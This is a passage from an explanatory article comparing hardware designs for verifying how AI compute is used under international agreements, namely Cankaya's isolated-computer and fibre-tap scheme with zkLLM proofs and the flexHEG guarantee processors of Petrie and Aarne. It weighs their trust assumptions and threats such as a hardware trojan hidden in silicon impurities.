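Each party can use ordinary GPUs for the heavy computation under the control of a small trusted computer. This computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the operator's claimed output, so a manipulated GPU can't just copy that output. This doesn't protect against an accidental bug that the operator's GPUs share, so the three systems also need different hardware and software.

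Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, in a fleet of 200,000 serving a 13-billion-parameter model, could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

In this design, each side must trust its own small computer, but there is no chip that both sides must trust. Both must trust the fibre splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. They also depend on guards, sensors and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps and that hidden radio or power-line signals carry very little data. Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya lists many open problems, including how the two sides would tell a technical fault from cheating.

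### Putting an open processor next to the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, place the monitor beside each accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main components. An open-source Guarantee Processor checks whether the accelerator's work complies with agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure around the hardware either reveals tampering or permanently disables the accelerator in response. The processor accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approve them.

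In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the Guarantee Processor, which could, for example, replace the network card. Petrie and Aarne argue that nobody then has to trust the accelerator's internal operation. The processor can also control the accelerator's use, so it could block some forbidden work before it starts or stop it midway, which Cankaya's later audits can't do. A cheaper version would change only the accelerator's firmware, but auditors would find it harder to verify that a proprietary chip's firmware behaves as intended.

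Users of flexHEG still have to trust that the factory built the published design, that the enclosure resists attack and that nobody has stolen the cryptographic keys. Adding the components to finished accelerators also requires protecting the supply chain. Petrie and Aarne aimed for deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimated that accelerators with the hardware built in would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

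The two designs rest on different assumptions about whether rival states could trust the same chip. Open designs and audits make such trust more plausible, but Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the distribution of impurities in its silicon. The change added no components and left the layout as it was, so even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. Two hostile governments therefore have good reason to prefer separate computers for each side. A domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer has less to fear from such an attack, and may place more value on flexHEG's ability to stop a run.
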